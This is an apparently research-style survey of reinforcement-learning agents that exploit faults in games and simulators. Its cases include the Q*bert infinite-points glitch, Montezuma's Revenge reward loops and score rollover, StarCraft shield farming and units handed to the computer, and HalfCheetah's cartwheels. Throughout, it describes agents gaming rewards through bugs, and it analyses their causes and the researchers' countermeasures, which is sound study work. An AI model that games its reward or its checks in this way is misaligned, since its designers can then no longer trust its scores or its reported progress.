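BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, said the behaviour did not look right but that he didn't think it would occur in the arcade game. He also said he did not know the code of the home version, which Dave Hampton programmed, according to Arcade History. Davis's comment is therefore good evidence about the arcade program but weak evidence about what caused the behaviour in the Atari 2600 version.

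The best evidence that the emulator didn't cause the glitch, as some players first suspected, comes from people who own the console. In the AtariAge forum thread *Qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), the user gsampson35 reported a video of himself triggering it on his own machine by following the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a collectors' list of the game's quirks, describes the same trick in more detail. Without the pause, a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally, both on a real console and in the emulator Stella. With the pause, Q\*bert can keep hopping on the finished pyramid, and he can return to the normal game by jumping onto the flying disc that remains at the lower left.

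These are hobbyists' reports, not controlled tests, but they are specific and anyone with a cartridge can check them. They attribute the fault to the game program rather than the emulator, and they cast doubt on the BBC's statement that no human player was believed to have found the trick. In the *Qbert infinite points* thread, a player called FujiSkunk wrote that he had seen the glitch often enough in earlier years to know it was a bug in the game, though he could never produce it at will. He remembered that it came from moving the joystick while the end-of-round bonus was being awarded, and was fairly sure Coily had to be on the pyramid at the time. He usually died before he could benefit from it.

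The most detailed explanation is in another AtariAge thread, *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, which the user LS650 opened in 2018. In July 2020 a user called ChildOfCv posted a theory there, based on how the program uses the console's memory. It goes as follows:

1. At the end of a round, a timer for the bonus counts down, and the next round begins when it reaches zero. The timer's place in memory comes directly after a list of the horizontal positions of falling objects, one for each row of the pyramid below the top.
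2. Coily occasionally moves two squares at once. He chooses his next square partway through his jumping animation, and if something sets the animation back at that moment, he chooses again. The end of a round sets it back.
3. In the agent's pattern, the round ends with Q\*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. A double move would take Coily to a seventh row, which does not exist.
4. The program would then store Coily's horizontal position one place past the end of the list, which is where the timer is. With a new value arriving there again and again, the timer would never reach zero.

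This would explain why the round does not end and why Coily is missing from the screen. It also agrees with what FujiSkunk had noticed two years earlier about the bonus and Coily. But ChildOfCv called it just a theory and had not reproduced the glitch on a system that shows the contents of memory. The theory would be easy to test because ALE exposes the console's memory, including the address that ChildOfCv identified as the timer's.

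If the theory is right, the fault is in the transition from one round to the next, not in the program's rule for the bonus. That would make the glitch a clear case of faulty dynamics.

### Jumping off the pyramid to kill Coily

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe a Q\*bert agent that collects some points and then stops working on the cubes. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and Coily follows and dies too. According to them, the agent loses a life, but killing Coily scores enough points to gain an extra one, so the cycle can repeat. On this account, the agent is exploiting the game's rules rather than a bug. It gains more by killing Coily than it loses by dying, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored more by circling than by racing.

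The explanation does not match the manual, which says that extra lives come from completing rounds, not from points. The agent had stopped completing rounds. Players have a simpler explanation. Atari Compendium lists a bug in which a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life. It credits the Freiburg researchers with a similar glitch in which the jump goes to the left. FujiSkunk reported that every time he does his version of the trick, Q\*bert appears to die but the death does not count.

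If the game does not deduct a life for this death, the agent needs no extra life to continue, and it earns 500 points for each Coily. The luring strategy would then probably be a second bug exploit in the same game. The manual suggests that Hampton did not intend Q\*bert to keep his life when a jump kills Coily. It warns that a Q\*bert who hops off the sides is lost, and it names a flying disc as the only way to get rid of Coily. A record of the lives count during one of these jumps would show whether the game deducts a life, but not what Hampton intended.

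### Earlier evolved agents and their endless loops

Evolved agents had found unlimited supplies of points in Atari games before. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) compared four ways of evolving neural networks on 61 games. Conventional neuroevolution, the simplest, mutates and recombines the weights of a network with a fixed structure. CMA-ES, a more elaborate relative of the strategy above, also learns which changes to combine. NEAT adds new nodes and connections, and HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a much larger one. Each search ran for 150 generations of 100 networks. Each network played one episode of at most 50,000 frames, or just under 14 minutes of console time, and selection was based on its score.

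Hausknecht and colleagues report "infinite score loops" in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, where only the frame limit kept the score finite. The loops differ a good deal:

- In Gopher, the loop depends on reactions so quick that a person could hardly keep it up for long.
- In Elevator Action, the agent repeats a sequence of timed jumps and ducks that dodges bullets and defeats enemies.
- In Krull, the agent gets an extra life each time it completes a sequence of play that it can repeat. Hausknecht and colleagues suspect a design flaw here, since most Atari games give extra lives at increasing score thresholds.

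None of these is clearly a bug. The first two look like skilled play with no natural end, and Krull seems to follow a rule that its designers chose badly. The luring strategy in Q\*bert would have been the same kind of loop as the one in Krull if Chrabaszcz and colleagues had been right about the extra life.

"Infinite" is also an extrapolation from 14 minutes of play, and it doesn't mean that the scores were high. HyperNEAT, which found the Gopher loop, scored at most 6,252 in that game, against 20,560 for a planning program that could try out moves in the emulator. The agents also faced the identical game in every episode, because the experiments didn't use random starts or sticky actions. To check for memorisation, the researchers replaced the screen with fixed random noise, and the evolved networks still scored far better than random play. A loop found this way might not work from a slightly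 different start, as the Q\*bert bug usually did not.

In Q\*bert, the best of the evolved policies scored 2,165 points. That is too low to include even one round bonus, so none of the best policies had completed the first pyramid. They could not have found the bug, which appears only after that. The best human score that Hausknecht and colleagues list is 119,300, about an eighth of what the later agent collected when the bug worked.

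### Whether later agents used the same bug

No published analysis appears to have traced a later high score in Q\*bert to this glitch or ruled it out. A score alone isn't enough to tell. At 3,625 points or a little more per round, an agent would need to complete roughly 270 pyramids to score 981,000 points, which a fast and careful player could in principle do without the glitch if episodes had no length cap. Telling the difference would require a video, or a count of completed rounds alongside the score.

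*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that when the score in Asterix, Video Pinball or Defender reaches a million, the agent receives a reward of minus one million, which resets its total to about zero. A weaker agent can therefore have a higher reported score than a stronger one. The paper does not report this reset for Q\*bert, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute their own score to the episode limit.

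According to Farama Foundation's *Qbert*, version 4 of the Q\*bert environment runs without sticky actions and version 5 runs with them. Sticky actions would disturb a policy that depends on one exact sequence of moves and a short pause, but the glitch would still be possible, since people have triggered it by hand. Players describe the luring jump as much easier to repeat, so an agent trained on version 5 is more likely to rely on that jump.

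## Errors in the Atari emulator and in the code around a game

The Q\*bert glitch appears to come from the cartridge itself, but agents also run into faults in the emulator and the code around a game. Several groups have reported oddities in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari 2600 game, which researchers have used for years to test how well agents explore. These oddities are unusually well documented. Some raised the agents' scores and others lowered them, and the groups did not always agree on whether the cartridge, the emulator or the surrounding code was at fault.

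### Why points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer through underground chambers, collecting keys, diamonds and other items while avoiding enemies and traps. Opening a door uses up a key and earns points. Each level leads to a treasure room, and from there the player moves to the next level. The player loses lives by making mistakes, and the game ends when none are left.

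In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of those five moves, so it is far smaller than any one of them. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, or more than nine hours of play at fifteen steps a second.

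An agent that learns only from rewards has almost nothing to learn from here. The methods that do well therefore explore the game much more thoroughly than random play does, so they encounter more of its bugs.

### A key that comes back

Salimans and Chen, at OpenAI, recorded one demonstration of the game. They described themselves as novice players and used a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes.

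At first, the agent began each episode in a saved state near the end of that recording and tried to earn at least as many points from there as the demonstrators had. Each time 20% of the parallel games matched or beat the demonstration, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. After about 50 billion frames, the agent was playing from the start. Its reward was the game score, with nothing extra for copying the demonstrators, so it could leave their route wherever another one earned more points.

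The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, partly by picking up more diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game (4:25 in the double-speed video), a key reappeared, and the agent took it and continued by a different route. The demonstrators had not known this was possible.

Sources disagree about whether this key comes from the game or the emulator. The paper calls it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", but according to the notes OpenAI published with the code, the agent learns to "exploit a flaw in the emulator". They cannot both be right, because a flaw in the emulator would not exist on a real console. Neither source gives evidence, but the paper's wording may be a correction, since it was published in December 2018, after the result first appeared in OpenAI's July blog post *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*.

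In a later paper, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) also call the returning key a feature. They point out that certain levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it. This is a good argument, because if the key came back only in the emulator, nobody could finish those levels on a console. Someone with a cartridge could settle the matter by waiting in the first room to see whether the key returns.

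If Mhammedi and Cohan are right, the software worked as the game's programmer intended, and the researchers didn't fully understand it. In that case, the agent's route was surprising but didn't exploit a bug. Salimans and Chen changed nothing in response.

Mhammedi and Cohan also left the key's behavior unchanged, and their agents benefited from it more. Some of their highest-scoring policies move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, instead of traveling to distant rooms for keys. This sometimes lets them finish a level faster. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the especially high scores of their best runs to this behavior. The best run averaged 263,111 points, compared with a mean of 196,312 over all ten. The score is legitimate, but it is a poor measure of exploration, since part of the difference between two agents may be due to one having learned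 to wait for the key.

### A reward for touching a platform

Mhammedi and Cohan's method starts with a search that uses no learned policy. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, and each copy takes mostly random actions. At short intervals, it picks a winner in each group, the surviving copy with the most points. It breaks ties by choosing the copy with the least familiar screen, judged by the error of a small network that gets better at predicting screens it has seen often. Copies that have lost a life restart from the winner's saved state. Every so often the whole group restarts from that state, and a group that has fallen behind on points restarts from the best state found in any group.

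Under these rules, a source of unlimited points is a trap. Points come first and unfamiliarity only breaks ties, so a single copy that keeps earning them soon becomes the ancestor of all the others. Mhammedi and Cohan found such a source in what they call the middle room, which contains a torch and a skull that rolls along a platform. The loop works as follows:

1. The agent hangs on the rope at the right of the room, carrying a key.
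2. It jumps to the left and, over the next few frames, approaches the skull's platform.
3. When it touches the platform, the game takes away the key and pays a reward.
4. The agent returns to the first room, collects the key once it has reappeared, and goes back to the rope.

The loop needs both the glitch and the returning key. Without the glitch, an agent can use keys only on doors, and each level has a limited number of doors. Without the returning key, the agent can score from the glitch only as often as it has a key to lose. The rule that returns the key is harmless in ordinary play, and some levels depend on it, but combined with the glitch it lets the agent score without limit.

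Mhammedi and Cohan do not explain what causes the glitch. The agent normally loses a key and gains points at a door, so the program may treat contact with the platform as contact with a door. They call the glitch a bug in Montezuma's Revenge in one place and an environment bug in another, and they report no test on a real console, so the emulator could also be the cause. Either way, the fault is in the dynamics, because the agent's inventory changes when it should not.

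Mhammedi and Cohan dealt with the glitch by changing the search rather than the game. Whenever a copy earns a reward, their program compares a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with stored pictures of the middle room. If the patch matches, the program checks the area around the rope in the last four frames for the burst of movement that a jump produces. If it finds one, it treats the copy as dead and, at the next opportunity, restarts it from the state of a copy that has not used the glitch. The second check is presumably there because the room also offers legitimate rewards, such as the torch. A copy that jumped off the rope and earned a legitimate reward in the same few frames would be treated as dead by mistake, and Mhammedi and Cohan do not estimate how often that happened.

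The rule applied only to the search. In the second stage, they trained a neural network on the best trajectories with the backward method of Salimans and Chen, using the game's ordinary rewards. Those rewards did not discourage the glitch, although training on demonstrations that never use it makes the network less likely to find it again.

They guarded the final scores against a different loop, which they describe as well known. By repeating a specific sequence of actions, an agent can stay in the treasure room and collect 1,000-point rewards indefinitely without moving on to the next level. Their evaluation program discards any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, so an agent could still keep up to 29 such rewards in a row. Discarding a game also gives a higher average than scoring it as zero, because the average then comes only from the remaining games.

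### A score that rolls over at a million

The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes a million, like the odometer of an old car, but ALE still computes the reward as the change in score. Suppose the score is 999,500 and the agent picks up an item worth 1,000 points. The counter then shows 500, and ALE computes a reward of

$$500 - 999{,}500 = -999{,}000$$

where the agent should have received +1,000. The reward is exactly a million too low.

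In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) describe this as an ALE bug, which they patched. Strictly, the error comes from both the game and ALE. The game's score counter rolls over, which a human player could correct for by adding a million, but ALE subtracts the previous score from the new one without allowing for the rollover. The error occurs even if the emulator reproduces the counter perfectly. The same reset affects Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender.

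Ecoffet and colleagues needed the patch because their search method, Go-Explore, scored high enough in Montezuma's Revenge to trigger the bug, which no earlier agent had done. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one by restoring the emulator's saved state, explores from there with random actions, and archives anything new. A second stage then trains a policy from the best trajectories. When the archive was organised by level, room, position and keys held, the trained policies averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million.

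Without the patch, a game that ended on that score would have been recorded as 731,645, below a weaker agent's 900,000. The distortion grows with longer games. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the usual limit of 400,000 frames, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of continuous play, enough to roll the counter over forty times.

The bug also changes which behaviour is best. If each rollover takes away a million points, no total can exceed 999,999, and the highest return goes to an agent that stops scoring just below the limit. Nobody seems to have trained an agent on the unpatched Montezuma's Revenge long enough to see whether it learns this. But the scores that Go-Explore's search reached in other games look very much like the result. Ecoffet and colleagues list the best end-of-game scores it found in 55 Atari games. None is above a million, and eight are within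 4,000 points of it:

| Game | Best end-of-game score, average of five searches |
|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 999,999 |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 |
| Q\*bert | 999,975 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 |
| Asterix | 999,500 |
| Battle Zone | 998,800 |
| Chopper Command | 996,220 |

The next highest score, in Alien, is 959,312. Every award in Q\*bert is a multiple of 25, so 999,975 is the last possible score below a million, and all five searches must have ended exactly there. (The figure does not show whether they used the scoring glitch, since ordinary play could also reach it in the time allowed.)

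Go-Explore's archive explains why its scores bunch just below a million. For each situation, including the end of the game, the archive keeps the trajectory with the highest score. A trajectory that passes a million loses a million points when the counter resets, so the archive keeps one that stopped short of a million instead. This explanation is safest for Asterix and Video Pinball, where researchers have documented the reset. In some of the other games, the counter may stop at its maximum, which would produce the same scores without any loss of points.

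Here, selection by score discards trajectories that trigger a fault because the fault loses points, whereas in Q\*bert the same kind of selection favoured networks that triggered a fault because it gained points. Neither search represents bugs or checks for them, so when an agent never triggers a particular fault, the reason may be only that the fault lowers its score.

The rollover would barely affect some learners, because their wrappers limit the size of each reward. One version of Go-Explore clips every game reward to the range from −2 to 2. That learner would receive the loss of 999,000 points as −2, and the next item worth 1,000 points would offset it with +2. The agent would have little reason to stop at a million, though its reported score would fall by a million every time it passed that mark.

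### A last life that blocks the next level

Ecoffet and colleagues found a second fault in ALE's version of the game. An agent on its last life cannot move on to the next level. They attribute this to the ALE implementation and say it does not happen in the original game, but they don't describe the mechanism. ALE has to work out from the console's memory when each game is over, so completing a level on the last life may happen to meet its condition for the end of the game.

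The fault affected the version of Go-Explore that does not restore saved states. It trains a policy to return to earlier situations by playing the game, then explores from there. Losing a life does not reduce the score, and the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. As a result, it often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare and could go no further.

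This bug hurt the agent, but the agent kept triggering it, unlike the searches that avoided the score rollover by stopping short of a million points. The likely reason is that the loss came late and was hard for the method to detect. The rollover penalty arrives on the same frame as the extra points. The last-life fault only withholds the rewards of a level that the agent never sees, perhaps minutes after it gave up the lives. This version of Go-Explore used a discount factor of 0.99, so if the agent sacrifices a life 1,000 decisions (a little over a minute of play) before it reaches the treasure room, then at the moment of the sacrifice a reward in the next level counts for about 0.004% of its full value.

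The archive probably made things worse because its record of a situation included the level, room, position and keys, but not the number of lives. When two trajectories reached the same situation, the archive could prefer the shorter one. A trajectory in which the agent died on purpose to save time would then replace a longer one in which it lost no lives.

Ecoffet and colleagues responded by ending the episode at the first death, for this version only. They argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier, which seems right, since the game is harder with one life than with several. It also removes the sacrifices, which the game's rules allow. Mhammedi and Cohan also treated any lost life as a failure during their search, but because it made exploration more efficient. Their demonstrations should therefore never reach the treasure room on a last life.

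Repairs that alter a game's memory can introduce new faults. Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, ends after twenty minutes. Mhammedi and Cohan wanted their search to run longer, so at every step their code writes 19:59 into the two bytes where the console stores the timer. They chose 19:59 because setting the timer to exactly 20:00 or 0:00 had unintended side effects on the game. They let the timer run normally when training the policy and computing the final scores.

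### Agents that handed their units to the computer

Code around a game can also give control of a unit to the wrong player. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge connects learning agents to StarCraft II, much as ALE connects an agent to an Atari game, and passes each agent's commands to one unit. A bug at the edge of the controlled area let agents hand their units to the game's built-in computer player.

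Giving unattended units to the computer player is not necessarily an error in StarCraft II. The case still meets the definition of a bug exploit because, with the boundary closed, no competent player controls the units that leave the fight.

This exploit could earn only a limited reward, unlike the loops in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that leave the area earn whatever the built-in player can win with their units. Early in training, when the agents fight badly, that is probably more than they could earn with their own commands. Agents that fought better than the computer would earn less by leaving. But agents that leave get little practice at fighting, so they may never become good enough to earn more by staying. Rising returns are a poor guide to progress here, because they measure how reliably the agents reach the exit.

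Every layer of the software worked properly in the benchmark's other exploit, in which agents repeatedly damaged Protoss shields and let them regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents kept doing this even when they could have destroyed the units.

Some invented numbers show why. Take an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Destroying it outright pays 150. An agent that strips the shield $n$ times, waiting for it to regrow in between, and then finishes the unit off earns

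$$50n + 100.$$

This is the ordinary reward for a kill when $n = 1$, but it rises to 600 when $n = 10$, four times as much for defeating the same enemy. If we ignore discounting and the risk of losing its own units, the agent does best to continue until the battle is nearly over.

The regrowth of the shields, like the return of the key in Montezuma's Revenge, is an intended rule that replaces something the agent has used up. The key gave endless points only because a glitch let the agent use it without opening a door. The agent could keep earning reward from the shields without a glitch, because it was rewarded for damage every time.

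According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents broke out of the controlled area after the researchers had closed the shield loop. The two exploits were in different layers, so closing the first did not prevent the second. It only removed a way to earn more reward than fighting did, and the agents then avoided the fight by exploiting the benchmark's own code.

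## Errors in simulated physics and in learned simulators

The faults in Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and the StarCraft benchmark came from software that behaved in ways its designers probably didn't intend. A physics engine can produce impossible motion even when its code works as intended, because it only approximates how real bodies move. The approximation gets worse under some conditions, such as very high speeds or bodies pressed hard together. If an agent earns more reward under those conditions, training pushes it toward them.

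### How an engine handles contact

A physics engine checks for contact only once per time step, which is often two thousandths of a second, so a foot that comes down at 5 metres a second can travel a centimetre between checks. The engine therefore often detects a collision only when the foot is already inside the floor, and it must then calculate a force that pushes the foot out.

The wrong force can create energy. A crude engine might remove every overlap within a single step of 0.002 seconds. If a robot pressed its foot one centimetre into the floor, this engine would have to push the foot out at 5 metres a second, which is fast enough to send a loose object 1.3 metres into the air. Spreading the correction over 20 steps would reduce the speed to 0.25 metres a second and the object's rise to 3 millimetres. Engines therefore tend to separate bodies gradually and allow some overlap in the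 meantime.

The engine MuJoCo builds this compromise into its model of contact. As MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, explains, all its contacts are soft, and the developers defend this on the grounds that real materials deform too. At each step the engine computes the acceleration $a_0$ that the bodies would have without any contact. It then looks for the acceleration $a$ that minimises

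$$\lVert a - a_0 \rVert_M^2 + s(Ja - a_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term, weighted by the masses $M$, keeps the motion close to what it would have been without contact. In the second term, the matrix $J$ converts joint accelerations into accelerations at the contact points. The reference $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the acceleration with which a damped spring would push the overlapping surfaces apart, and $s$ is a penalty for departing from it. The contact forces result from this trade-off. No surface is completely solid, so a large enough force can push one body partway into another. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders removed ramps from the game by forcing them through a wall.

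The engine has no formula for the minimum, so a solver approaches it by repeated improvement and usually stops early to save time. This causes little error for typical robots. The developers found that ten passes of an older solver gave results practically indistinguishable from the exact minimum. For much harder problems, MuJoCo offers an optional check that recalculates the forces exactly in reverse and records the discrepancy.

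MuJoCo also leaves out a term in its contact calculation that is too complicated to compute. The term describes how the geometry of a contact changes as the bodies move, so the error from omitting it is negligible when a robot stands still and grows as the robot tumbles faster.

### Energy from nothing

The integrator, the rule that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions, can create energy too. The standard illustration is a weight on a spring. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point, $v$ its velocity and ω the stiffness of the spring, expressed as a frequency, so that the acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, uses the old values for everything:

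$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

Per unit of mass, the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. Substituting the new values gives

$$E' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + hv)^2\right] = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E,$$

because the two terms that contain $xv$ cancel. A real spring without friction keeps its energy forever. This one gains energy at every step, whatever the weight is doing.

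With ω = 100 and $h$ = 0.002, the factor is 1.04 per step. After 100 steps, or a fifth of a second, the energy has grown about 50-fold. The weight has swung back and forth about three times, and its swings are seven times as wide as at the start. Shorter steps help, but they slow the simulation down:

| Integrator | Time step (seconds) | Energy after 0.2 seconds, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
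| Explicit Euler | 0.002 | 50 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.001 | 7.3 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.0001 | 1.2 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.002 | between 0.91 and 1.11 |

MuJoCo's default integrator, which it calls "Euler", is the semi-implicit scheme in the last row, with extra treatment for joint damping. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. For the spring, updating the position with the new velocity instead of the old one keeps $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 xv$ exactly constant. This quantity stays close to twice the energy, so the energy oscillates slightly but does not build up.

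The protection fails once ω$h$ exceeds 2, when the spring is too stiff for the time step. With the same step of 0.002 seconds and ω = 1,100, the swings grow about 2.4-fold at every step, or about 7,000-fold in ten steps. A very hard contact behaves like a very stiff spring, so an engine cannot stop feet from sinking into the floor simply by making the floor harder.

MuJoCo's documentation includes models that some of its own integrators cannot simulate stably. In one, an ellipsoid rolls down a slope, and the simulation quickly diverges under the default method. In another, a complicated pendulum diverges under both the default and the integrator that the developers now recommend. A slower method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, conserves the pendulum's energy well. The fully implicit integrator does not diverge, but it makes the pendulum lose energy.

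MuJoCo's recommended integrator partly ignores how forces change in fast rotation. The developers explain that those forces change rapidly only in complex pendulums and fast-spinning bodies, which they call uncommon. This approximation is reasonable for simulating robots that people have designed to walk or grasp, but it is riskier when a learner chooses the motion, because a robot that earns reward by spinning will often spin fast.

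A model's designer can also add energy to a simulation by mistake. MuJoCo lets designers write a joint's damping as a polynomial in its velocity. If the damping force is set to $-(v - 0.1\,v|v|)$, it opposes the motion below a speed of 10 but accelerates the joint above that speed. The documentation warns that such coefficients inject energy, but MuJoCo does not check for them. Neither training nor testing would reveal the mistake if the joint stayed below a speed of 10.

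### A half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel

The best-documented exploit of this kind comes from HalfCheetah, a common MuJoCo benchmark with a two-dimensional, two-legged robot driven by six motors. As in the humanoid task, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, but the episode does not end when the robot falls over.

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, were not looking for simulator faults. They wanted to know how much a learning method called PETS would gain from better hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher normally fixes before training, such as the learning rate. PETS is model-based, which means that it learns to predict the environment and plans with its predictions:

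1. It plays one episode of 1,000 decisions in MuJoCo, at first with random actions, and records what happened.
2. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. In the next episode, it tries out many possible action sequences on the networks before each decision and acts on the plan with the highest predicted reward.
4. It adds the new data to the old and repeats, for 300 episodes in all.

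The researchers compared several automatic tuning programs. Population-based training was the most successful during the search. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, changing the copied settings slightly at random, so settings can change during training.

Most tuned agents learned to run, with returns of around 10,000. A few learned to cartwheel repeatedly instead and built up far higher speeds. When population-based training adjusted the settings for the prediction networks, the five best learners averaged returns of about 50,000. Some went so fast that the numbers in the simulation overflowed and the run crashed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post by four of the paper's authors, reproduces MuJoCo's warning of an undefined,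 infinite or huge acceleration about 40 simulated seconds into an episode.

Agents learned to cartwheel by first falling over. An agent that falls at first scores worse than one that runs, but it can turn the fall into a cartwheel. One of the tuning programs had a safeguard that returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. When this safeguard was on and the program was tuning the planner's settings, the agents learned to run fast but never to cartwheel, because the program kept undoing the falls.

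In the original runs, when the program replaced a learner, it copied over the better learner's recorded experience along with its networks. When Zhang and colleagues stopped copying the experience, the average of the top five fell by 75%, which would leave about 12,500 points, not far above a running gait. This suggests that the networks needed records of successful rolls before PETS could plan them reliably.

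### Whether the cartwheel breaks the physics

Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to "a bug in Mujoco" in one place and to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment in another. Neither description shows that a fault produced the high score. A return of 50,000 over 1,000 decisions means an average speed of about 50 metres a second, or 180 kilometres an hour. That speed is absurd for a robot of this size, but a simple calculation shows that the laws of friction allow it.

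On flat ground, only friction can push the robot forward, and friction cannot exceed the coefficient of friction μ times the force that presses the robot against the ground. Averaged over a long run, the pressing force equals the robot's weight, since the robot does not keep rising. The average forward acceleration therefore cannot exceed μ$g$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. An episode lasts 50 simulated seconds, so the robot covers about 2,500 metres. From a standing start at a steady acceleration $a$, the distance is

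$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a \times 50^2 = 1{,}250\,a,$$

which makes $a$ equal to 2 metres per second squared. A coefficient of friction of 0.2 would be enough, and many dry surfaces offer more. The robot also meets no air resistance, because MuJoCo computes drag only if the model gives the surrounding air a density or viscosity, and HalfCheetah's does not.

The simulation is much less reliable at 50 metres a second. HalfCheetah uses a time step of a hundredth of a second, so the robot moves half a metre per step. If it rolls like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns 57 degrees per step, and the engine checks for contact with the ground in only about six positions per turn. At 100 metres a second, which the robot would reach by the end of the episode if it accelerated steadily, there are about three positions per turn.

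The cartwheel probably begins as a legitimate but ungainly way to move and becomes less accurate as it speeds up. It is unclear how much of the 50,000 depends on this inaccuracy. A good test would be to run the same policy with a much shorter time step and see how much of the speed remains. The crash is easier to classify, because MuJoCo's documentation warns that a simulation becomes unstable if its time step is too long. The right length depends on the model and how it moves, and the designers of HalfCheetah chose a step that suits running.

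Lambert and colleagues call the solution exploitative, but they also conclude that existing algorithms have a much higher ceiling than people expected. That is true of the score, but the results show much less about running, since the gain from about 10,000 to 50,000 came from a change of gait that no real robot of this kind could be expected to copy. Lambert and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that the best algorithms had nearly exhausted the realistic behaviours in MuJoCo, and they ask for new simulators and tasks.

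*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) argues that tuning exploits a simulator even when the simulator has no bugs. A researcher can reset the simulator for each setting and discard the results of the settings that did badly, whereas a robot in the real world would have to live with those failures. This is a broader sense of "exploit" than the one for bugs, but both kinds occurred in HalfCheetah. Learners that fell over and never recovered used up only computing time, so the tuning programs could run many learners that fell to find the few whose falls became cartwheels.

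### A table that moved and a block that weighed almost nothing

Sometimes the physics engine works correctly but the description of the world it simulates is wrong. FetchPush is a MuJoCo benchmark in which a robot arm must push a box across a table to a target position. In 2018 a user reported that an arm trained on this task had reached the goal by moving the table.

The method in that report was hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the box's final position as if it had been the target. If the arm accidentally bumps the table and moves the box, the method records a successful way to move a box to that spot. Nothing in the method favors pushes that leave the table where it was.

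The trick works only if the task measures the box's position relative to the room. If the target were attached to the table, moving the table would not bring the box closer to the target. Either fixing the table to the floor or defining the target relative to the table would therefore remove the exploit.

A table that slides when shoved hard obeys the laws of physics, but the designers had assumed it would stay put. If they meant to fix it in place, the case meets the definition of a bug exploit. The evidence is weaker than for HalfCheetah because it comes from one user's report about one trained arm.

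Another arm benchmark, Pusher, contained a similar error for several versions. According to the version history in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of training environments, version 5 fixed a bug by raising the density of the object that the arm pushes above that of air. Such a light object offers almost no resistance, so a policy that learned to push it very gently might fail with a normal block. The error matters even when agents don't exploit it, because pushing the object to the target works in both versions but the scores are not comparable.

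### Strange gaits that obey the physics

Simulated evolution produced both real physics exploits and movements that were only odd long before deep reinforcement learning. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, together with the control systems that moved them, and scored them on tasks such as swimming and walking. He warned that the creatures would inevitably discover any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, even rounding errors.

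Sims also had to deal with creatures that exploited a flaw in his test of walking, although the physics was correct. A tall creature could gain speed by falling over, without using its muscles. If its centre of mass drops by 2 metres, it gains enough energy to move at about 6 metres a second. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle into its lowest stable position before scoring began.

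*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of stories from evolutionary computation by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, includes a similar case, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna and colleagues, retells the story, compares the robot to the humanoid that slid along on its hips, and presents both as evidence that optimizers routinely find such exploits. But neither account describes the simulator breaking a physical law, and real animals and machines can move on their backs.

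DeepMind's discussion of specification gaming includes an example that is harder to classify, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. DeepMind calls this an exploit of a simulator bug but doesn't identify the bug. The simulator was at fault if the legs passed through each other before they locked, but if they only tangled, a real robot might manage the same slide on a slippery floor. DeepMind argues that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction that the agent can exploit, rather than the bug itself. That diagnosis fits the odd gaits as well as the bugs, since Sims and the hexapod's designers also started from a simplified idea of how a body moves. The two need different fixes, however, because more accurate physics would remove an energy leak but would not stop a robot from sliding on its hips.

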